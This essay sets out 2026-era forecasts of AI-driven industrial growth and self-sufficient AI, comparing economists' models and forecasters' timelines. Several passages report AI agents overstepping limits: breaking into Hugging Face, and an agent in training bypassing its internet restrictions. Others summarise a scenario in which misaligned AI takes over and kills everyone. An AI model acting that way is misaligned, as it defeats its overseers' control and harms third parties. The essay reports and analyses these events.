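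Jones and Tonetti's framework supports this arithmetic. Suppose people do every task, all tasks matter equally, and machines then become infinitely good at 95 percent of them. With σ at 0.3, output rises only 3.6-fold if workers stay where they are, but about 72-fold if they all move into the remaining 5 percent. If they move, output would rise 20-fold even if tasks could not replace each other at all. The two sides therefore differ mainly over how soon machines could do 95 percent of tasks. If machines took over a steady 4 percent of the remaining tasks each year, the starting rate in Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario, automating 95 percent of the tasks that people still do would take 75 years, whereas Binder's timeline starts when AI can already do all cognitive work.

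The tasks that limit GDP growth may not limit an industry that serves itself. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people may keep for decades include calming a patient with dementia, running a kindergarten class, and rewiring a renovated building. Of these, only the wiring would be a weak link for such an industry. The other two could hold down GDP, but a steel mill doesn't need them.

Binder's reply fails if the replaced workers can't do the work that remains. Suppose an industry has a million workers, and 50,000 of them do the task that machines can't. If all of them could learn it, output could grow 20-fold. If the task takes years of training and only 150,000 people have the skill, output can only triple. Higher pay would attract trainees, but training them might take longer than the economy takes to double.

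The leftover jobs might also be scattered, as Lee expects, and some are urgent. If a chip plant needs a specialist within the hour, former office workers can't fill the gap, however many are available, and neither can a specialist on another continent. Remote-controlled robots would help with both the distance and the urgency, but only if the difficulty was getting a person there rather than doing the work.

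Even where the reply succeeds, it shows that industry could grow, not that it could run without people. An industry that had grown 20-fold with people doing a twentieth of the tasks would stop if those people died. Economic Innovation Group's *The Last Ten Per Cent* argues that partial automation can make the remaining human work more valuable, so these people might have considerable bargaining power while they were still needed. The effect becomes harder to predict once employers can credibly threaten to automate the rest.

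### Why some forecasts are so low

The best-known low forecast comes from the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu. His paper *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) estimates the gain in productivity by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. According to *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique, the share is 4.6 percent because AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, and about 23 percent of those would be worth automating. If AI made those tasks 15 percent cheaper, productivity would rise by 0.7 percent in total. Acemoglu himself forecasts a rise of less than 0.1 percentage points a year over a decade.

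Acemoglu's estimate is small because it multiplies the cost savings from AI by the small share of work he expects AI to do profitably within ten years. Binder estimates that robots and computing could eventually do a person's job for about 8 percent of today's wage. If labour makes up 60 percent of costs and becomes 92 percent cheaper, the same multiplication gives a gain of 55 percent, about 80 times Acemoglu's figure. Even that would be too low, because the formula is accurate only for small changes and leaves out the possibility of manufacturing more workers. Acemoglu's ten-year forecast is therefore of almost no use for estimating how fast a fully automated industry could grow.

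Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of the inputs to Acemoglu's calculation and found a gain of 0.7 points a year, at least seven times his. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) does the same kind of calculation with newer data and counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. Epoch AI built a model in which spending on chips and research quickly automates more tasks. Its default scenario had the world economy growing by 23 percent in 2027, which astonished the two economists who discuss it in *Techno prophets try macroeconomics*. Models of tasks can produce almost any growth rate, depending on the assumptions about how many tasks AI will take over and when.

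### Research or ordinary work?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect very fast growth but doubt that automated research will be its main source. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they estimate that research and development (R&D) accounted for only about a fifth of the growth in American output per hour since 1988. Output per hour grew by an average of 1.9 percent a year. Private R&D contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that, and public R&D contributed another 0.2, though the public figure is a rougher estimate. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment, and the rest came from sources such as practice and better management.

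The United States spends about 20 times as much on ordinary labour as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett conclude that companies would earn more by automating ordinary jobs than by automating research. Companies in the larger economy could then buy more equipment and learn from making more goods. This is close to Binder's view that an industrial explosion needs no new science. On either view, a slowdown in AI research wouldn't necessarily prevent one.

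They also expect AI to automate many ordinary jobs before it fully automates research. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, and for only one of the five most important. This argument doesn't fit AI research well, since most of that work happens on computers. By mid-2026, AI systems were writing most of Anthropic's code, while nine in ten executives in a large survey reported no effect from AI on their firms' employment or productivity. But the argument remains plausible for research that needs a laboratory. If it is right, AI would put many people out of work before growth became explosive, and voters would have time to demand limits.

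### Who would buy the output?

An automated economy can grow without selling anything to consumers. If machines did all the work, wages would disappear, and companies would lose the customers who had lived on wages. The money from sales would go to the machines' owners instead, who could spend it on themselves or on more machines. At Binder's fastest growth rates, they would spend all of it on machines. Steel mills would sell to robot factories, which would sell robots to mines.

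Private investors buy machines because they expect to profit from them later, so someone must eventually want what the machines help produce. People have plenty left to want, since giving everyone a wealthy American's standard of living would take more than ten times today's output. Whether they could pay for it depends on who owns the machines and how governments tax and share the income. If workers lost their wages years before any new payments began, sales of consumer goods would fall, and companies might cancel planned factories.

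Rivalry gives states another reason to buy. A government that believed growth could put it far ahead of other countries would pay for steel and drones whether or not consumers wanted them. Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output so that rivals don't overtake them. A country with a fifth of the world's output would match the rest of the world after doubling its output twice, if the others' output didn't grow. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether a leading country could outgrow the whole world this way, and whether twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year lead in technology.

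Weak demand for AI labour could slow growth sooner. In October 2026, Epoch AI asked whether there would be enough work for hundreds of millions of AI agents, because companies were building enough computing power to run more agents than the United States has workers. If the agents were too unreliable to fill that many jobs, AI companies would earn less and could buy fewer chips. Machines that acted for themselves would not face this limit, because they would need materials and energy but not customers.

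### Permits, opposition and slow adoption

A factory owner who has the money and the robots may still need planning permission, a grid connection and insurance. How much these slow growth depends on whether they impose a delay or a limit. In the earlier example, an industry doubles every 14 months when materials wait half a year for new plants to open. If permits tied up materials for another two years, it would double every 24 months. The actual slowdown could be smaller, since companies can apply for a permit long before they buy any steel.

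A fixed limit on how many plants can open each year slows growth far more. If a grid operator can connect only ten large plants a year, then ten open every year, however many the robots could build. Owners could avoid this limit by generating their own power, but that wouldn't help if a government approved only ten plants a year.

In an interview for Forethought's podcast, Binder argued that doubling would take roughly a year even under heavy regulation. The data behind that estimate include the cost of following American rules in 2017, such as pollution and building safety rules, but can't include the cost of rules written to stop robots from replacing people.

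Restrictions were common in 2026, but the world's AI computing power kept growing rapidly. Local opposition stopped some American data centres, and the US government banned some Chinese robots. It also temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model, days after its release, because the model was so good at hacking, as Binder notes. Controls like these matter more to an industry that buys parts from all over the world than to one that makes its own.

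Liability could also slow automated growth. If a robot crew damages a power line, the owner, the robot's manufacturer and the AI company might each blame the others. Insurers would probably want accident records before setting a price, and a new machine has none. Companies can avoid this problem by starting on sites they own, where a mistake mostly harms their own property.

There is evidence for both fast and slow adoption. Binder says generative AI has spread faster than personal computers or the internet did. He expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars, which needed roads and petrol stations. A speaker on Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040* also says that AI is spreading extraordinarily fast and that the expected obstacles haven't appeared. The survey of executives suggests slower adoption. Both can be true, because people can start using a chatbot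 in a day, while a firm may need years to reorganise its work around AI. Slow adoption in 2026 is also weak evidence that adoption will stay slow, because the change may come in jumps. Economic Innovation Group notes that automating one task can make it more worthwhile to automate another, so firms may adopt a whole package of tools at once.

### Choosing to slow down

AI companies showed in 2026 that they can stop profitable work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September, after an agent in training bypassed its internet restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent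 bypasses internet curbs*.

Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that companies should pace development. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

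The pauses followed specific failures, and OpenAI intended to resume once it had better safeguards. They are good evidence that a company will stop when it loses control of its own systems, but much weaker evidence that it would give up growth while everything was working. Anthropic had loosened its own commitment in February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company dropped a pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

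Binder thinks competition would undermine restraint in industry too. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to another. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing robots and AI, and the temptation would grow as the rewards became clear. The catch-up model described earlier supports part of this, because a tenfold cut in outside investment delayed the doubling of total output by just under four years. A few willing countries could therefore be enough to start the process.

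At first, only some countries could start an automated industry, because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips and a handful of countries make the equipment for chip plants. The countries that control this supply could hold back the rest if they agreed with one another. Limits on industry would also be easier to check than limits on AI research, because satellites can photograph mines, power stations and large factories but not changes to training code. Their control over supply would last only until another country could make its own chips and robots, so an agreement to limit automated industry would be easiest to enforce before such an industry existed.

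## When forecasters expect each step, and on what assumptions

The time available to reach such an agreement depends on how soon machines could run industry by themselves. Cotra thinks this could happen by early 2031, while Lee's median estimate is about 50 years away and he thinks it might never happen. Most forecasts put automated AI research earlier, but they are unstable. In less than two years, one group moved its dates several years later and then several years earlier.

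### Automated AI research

The AI Futures Project, whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, forecasts two milestones in AI research. An automated coder exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A superhuman AI researcher exists once the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

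In January 2026 the group expected automated coding in the early 2030s, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his own median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

The group originally predicted these dates by extending METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. In its simplest version, the speed-up minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI already made programmers twice as fast, that the doubling time was five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold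 speed-up. The speed-up minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of about May 2028.

Small changes to these estimates matter. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, would bring the date forward to November 2027. If AI made programmers only 1.2 times as fast in August, the date would be May 2029. (METR found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times in one study, but thought that was too low.)

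The largest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. Until then, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at only 50 percent.

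They put the speed-up due to AI at 1.7-fold, which matches 2^0.8. Raising METR's range of 1.3 to 3 to the same power gives 1.2 to 2.4, so the evidence behind this large change is very uncertain. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees with the direction of the change but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless someone slows progress down.

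Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, forecast slower progress in March. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he describes agents that did 3 to 12 months' worth of useful programming when they could easily check their own work. This led him to nearly double his probability of full research automation by the end of 2028, to a little under 30 percent. But the agents were bad at choosing which ideas to pursue, and he thinks their judgement is improving much more slowly than their other skills.

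Clark put the chance that AI would build its own successor with no human involvement at 30 percent by 2027 and roughly 60 percent by the end of 2028, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) set March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher. That target shows what OpenAI is trying to do, but it is weaker evidence of what the company will achieve.

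The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys panels of experts and superforecasters, reports much later dates. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone and conditions | Forecast |
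|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, with no substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI builds its successor with no human involvement | 30% by 2027, 60% by end of 2028 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher (a company target) | March 2028 |
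| Cotra | Early 2026 | Parity in AI research | Median early 2030 |
| Greenblatt | March 2026 | Parity in AI research, with ordinary regulation but mostly no aggressive slowdown | Median early 2031 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI, if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists (an 80% chance) | Median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |

### From research to robots in *AI 2027*

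The best-known scenario connecting these steps is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In it, AI agents automate programming and then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, the AI systems kill everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres. Cotra points out that the misaligned system becomes self-sufficient partly by getting people to supply the infrastructure it needs.

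The scenario's path to a robot economy assumes that automated research leads to superintelligence within about a year, that people help build the new industry, and that this industry can run without them two and a half years later. The last assumption is the boldest. Denain and Rivière think that if demand for robots jumped at the end of 2027, manufacturers could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, six months after the killings. With realistic delays, energy output in Binder's sector-by-sector model takes about four years to double for the first time. Neither estimate includes superintelligent management or new technology, so the scenario depends on superintelligence greatly speeding up physical construction.

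The authors were not certain of the scenario's dates. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. A long tail of later dates can push the median past the most likely year.

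*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the quantities it could measure were changing at about 65 percent of the pace the scenario predicted, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In the scenario, AI advances from automated coding to superintelligence between 21 and 33 months after publication in April 2025. At 65 percent of the pace, that becomes 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. By August 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised their estimate of the pace to between 70 and 90 percent.

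In August, they judged that AI's effect on the speed of research was much further behind the scenario than their other measures were. Three months later, they judged it to be five months ahead of the scenario. The later estimate is better because METR had access to Anthropic's internal data, but a reversal this large shows how hard the effect is to measure. None of these grades covers the robot economy, because the scenario puts it after 2027.

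*A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a slower scenario from November 2025, changes the order of events. Robots take basic physical service jobs between 2030 and 2032, and AI becomes superhuman at coding only in 2032. If software progress is slow, manufacturers have more time to build robots before AI research is automated, and the later steps might then follow quickly.

### Robots and self-sufficient industry

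Fewer people have forecast when robots will do most manual work, but some questions on the forecasting site Metaculus cover parts of it. Epoch AI launched a series of robotics questions there in April 2026, alongside Denain and Rivière's report. In October, Metaculus users expected commercially available robots to assemble IKEA furniture on their own in November 2029 and a personal computer in February 2030. They expected general-purpose robots to build a small house in August 2032. Only 16 to 32 people had answered each question, so a few new forecasters could move the dates.

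The computer question is a useful test of the fine work that repairing robots would require. Price looks like less of an obstacle. In July, 112 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* gave a 74 percent chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video would cost less than $20,000 before 2030. Unitree's G1 already costs less than that, so most of the uncertainty is about whether such a robot could learn new tasks from video.

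| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone and conditions | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | October 2026 | Commercial robots build a personal computer on their own | February 2030 |
| Metaculus | October 2026 | General-purpose robots build a small house on their own | August 2032 |
| Cotra | Early 2026 | Parity in AI production | Median mid-2032 |
| Greenblatt | March 2026 | Parity in AI production, related research and war, mostly assuming no aggressive slowdown | Median late 2034 |
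| Cotra | January 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | Possible within 5 years, more likely than not within 10 |
| Lee | 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | Under 10% within 20 years, median 50 years, 10–20% never |

For the earlier steps, Cotra guessed in Planned Obsolescence that AI research would reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that and supremacy within another year. She told 80,000 Hours that AI would probably outperform the best human experts at all remote work in the early 2030s. It could then use human labour to build robots, and within a year or two the machines might be able to do all the work needed to make more of themselves.

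If the Metaculus users are right about houses, Cotra's median date for parity in AI production falls slightly before general-purpose robots can build a small house unaided. Both forecasts could be right if specialised machines do most of the work, or if people still do some of the construction. They would be hard to reconcile if the industry had to build its own power stations and chip plants using general-purpose robots.

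### Why Cotra and Lee are decades apart

Cotra and Lee disagree much less about AI research than their forecast dates suggest. In the debate, Cotra recalls a tweet in which Lee said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the mental abilities needed for self-sufficiency within ten years. They disagree mainly about what would happen once AI had those abilities.

Lee's 50-year median includes 10 to 20 years for building a large fleet, which leaves roughly 30 to 40 years before the first robot with human abilities. This suggests that most of the 50 years would pass before there is a machine good enough to copy. He compares the problem to building a bird. Aircraft outperform birds in many ways, but engineers are nowhere near making a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. Steel and plastic may similarly be the wrong materials for a hand that heals itself.

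Cotra expects companies to automate physical production and software at the same time, while AI becomes much more intelligent. Companies could then use better AI in plants that are already heavily automated. She expects adoption within the AI industry to take a couple of years. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander guesses that AI will take about ten years to spread through the wider economy, compared with about 20 for personal computers after they became invaluable for most jobs. His figure covers all kinds of AI use, so it is a loose guide to robots, which also have to be manufactured.

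The following sum illustrates which stage matters most. The fast figures loosely follow Cotra and start from the end of 2026. The slow figures add up to Lee's median, but Lee hasn't divided it this way, and the split between physical skill and durability is arbitrary.

| Stage, in years | Fast | Slow | Total if only this stage is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do the mental work | 3 | 10 | 14 |
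| AI learns the physical work | 1 | 5 | 11 |
| Robots become durable and cheap to repair | 1 | 20 | 26 |
| Robots spread through the supply chain | 2 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 7 | 50 | |

On these numbers, the date depends most on how long it takes to develop durable robots. If that takes 20 years and everything else goes quickly, the total rises from 7 years to 26. A slow rollout alone raises it to 20 years. Slow progress in AI research, which gets most of forecasters' attention, raises it only to 14.

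These stages would overlap, however, since engineers can work on better gears before AI research is automated. If they start on durability immediately, and the rollout begins once both the AI and the robots are ready, the slow total falls from 50 years to 35. The total is 22 years if only durability is slow and 19 if only the rollout is slow, so durability still matters most, but not by much. Early success in AI research might also shorten the later stages, because better AI could help design the robots.

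Adding medians is also misleading. Suppose two stages are equally likely to take one, two or six years each. The median for each is two years, but the median for their total is seven, because one six-year stage is enough to bring the total to at least seven. For the same reason, the gap between two medians exceeds the usual wait between the events. Greenblatt's medians for research parity and for AI that outperforms top experts at all remote work are about three and a half years apart, but he expects a wait of about 1.75 years if parity arrives before 2035.

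AI might also become self-sufficient without ordinary robots. Cotra thinks superintelligent systems could direct laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, and she finds it hard to give this a very low probability. Lee accepts that sufficiently smart AI would probably find some way, but thinks this might require a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop. If robots had a 40 percent chance of making AI self-sufficient by 2036, an independent route with a 15 percent chance would raise the overall chance to 49 percent.

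More argument may not bring the two sides together. In her 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra says that people who expect slow change point to more than a century of growth at about 2 percent a year, through electricity, television and computers. People who expect fast change look back thousands of years, to when growth may have been 0.1 percent a year, and see acceleration. Each side also has a reason to dismiss the other's arguments. Those who expect slow change have seen many predicted revolutions fail to raise growth, while those who expect fast change have examined many supposed bottlenecks and found none that would hold growth to 2 percent. Both historical patterns are real, but neither includes machines that can replace all human labour, so neither tells us much about how durable robot joints will be in 2035.

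### Different definitions and conditions

Cotra warns that when a milestone seems only a few years away, changing its definition can easily double or triple the median wait. She has previously defined full automation of AI research as the point when firing all the leading company's technical staff would slow progress by less than 25 percent. Greenblatt uses a threshold of 5 percent. On that definition, he gives full automation about a 26 percent chance by the end of 2028, compared with 30 percent for parity. His forecast for parity in AI production also differs from Cotra's because he requires the machines to be good at winning wars.

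Vague terms can hide even larger disagreements. Cotra once sat on a panel where about seven of ten people said they expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do everything humans can. Eight of the ten then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade. When she asked about this, some replied that AGI had no clear meaning or that it more or less existed already. The heads of AI companies are no more precise. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying in July 2026, "We are, like, in the singularity now," a claim that would be hard to disprove with any observation.

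Different definitions explain only part of the gap between the 2027 and 2050 forecasts. An AI system could surpass every AI researcher and still fail the Forecasting Research Institute's test because it was worse at law than a good lawyer. But if it sped up research as much as Lifland and colleagues expect, it would probably not need another 23 years to learn law, so the panel must also expect slower progress. The institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

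Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause. Christiano could be right even if Lee is right about robots, because AI systems that had taken over could still rely on human workers. Lee thinks AI could in theory run a society of willing people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them.

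Forecasts depend on the conditions they assume as much as on their definitions. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project clarified that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible, without delays from government intervention, for example. Its supporting documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such delays, but some members had been assuming there would be none. Its earlier and later medians are therefore not strictly comparable.

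A forecast that assumes nobody intervenes is useful to someone deciding whether to slow AI down, but it doesn't predict when a milestone will arrive. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody intervenes, and a 30 percent chance that somebody delays it beyond that year. The overall probability for 2027 is then 42 percent. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were short, but they show that the chance of a delay isn't zero.

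### What would change their minds

Cotra wants to know why robots lack good hands. If someone could build an excellent hand for $100 million, the problem would be cost, and mass production might solve it. If nobody knows how to build one at any price, she would have to allow more time for the robot route. She would also like to see graphs of how quickly robot hands are improving and how many humanoids companies make. She would forecast a later date for the robot route if general-purpose robot control made no progress over the next few years.

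Lee would watch the cost and repair of humanoid robots as well as their numbers. Shipments grew very quickly in 2026, but manufacturers have published little about how often their robots break down. The most useful figures would be how many hours a robot works between repairs in an ordinary factory and how much labour each repair takes.

Cotra and Lee would draw different conclusions if specialised machines took over more of the work in chip plants and power stations while companies built few humanoids. Cotra would count this as progress towards self-sufficiency, because AI systems would depend on fewer people. Lee would see it as a sign that people would keep an essential role. Cotra wants a study of TSMC's automation, which would help to settle this if someone repeated it every year. The results would favour Lee if specialised machines reduced the number of routine jobs but not the number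 of repair workers, and Cotra if they reduced both.
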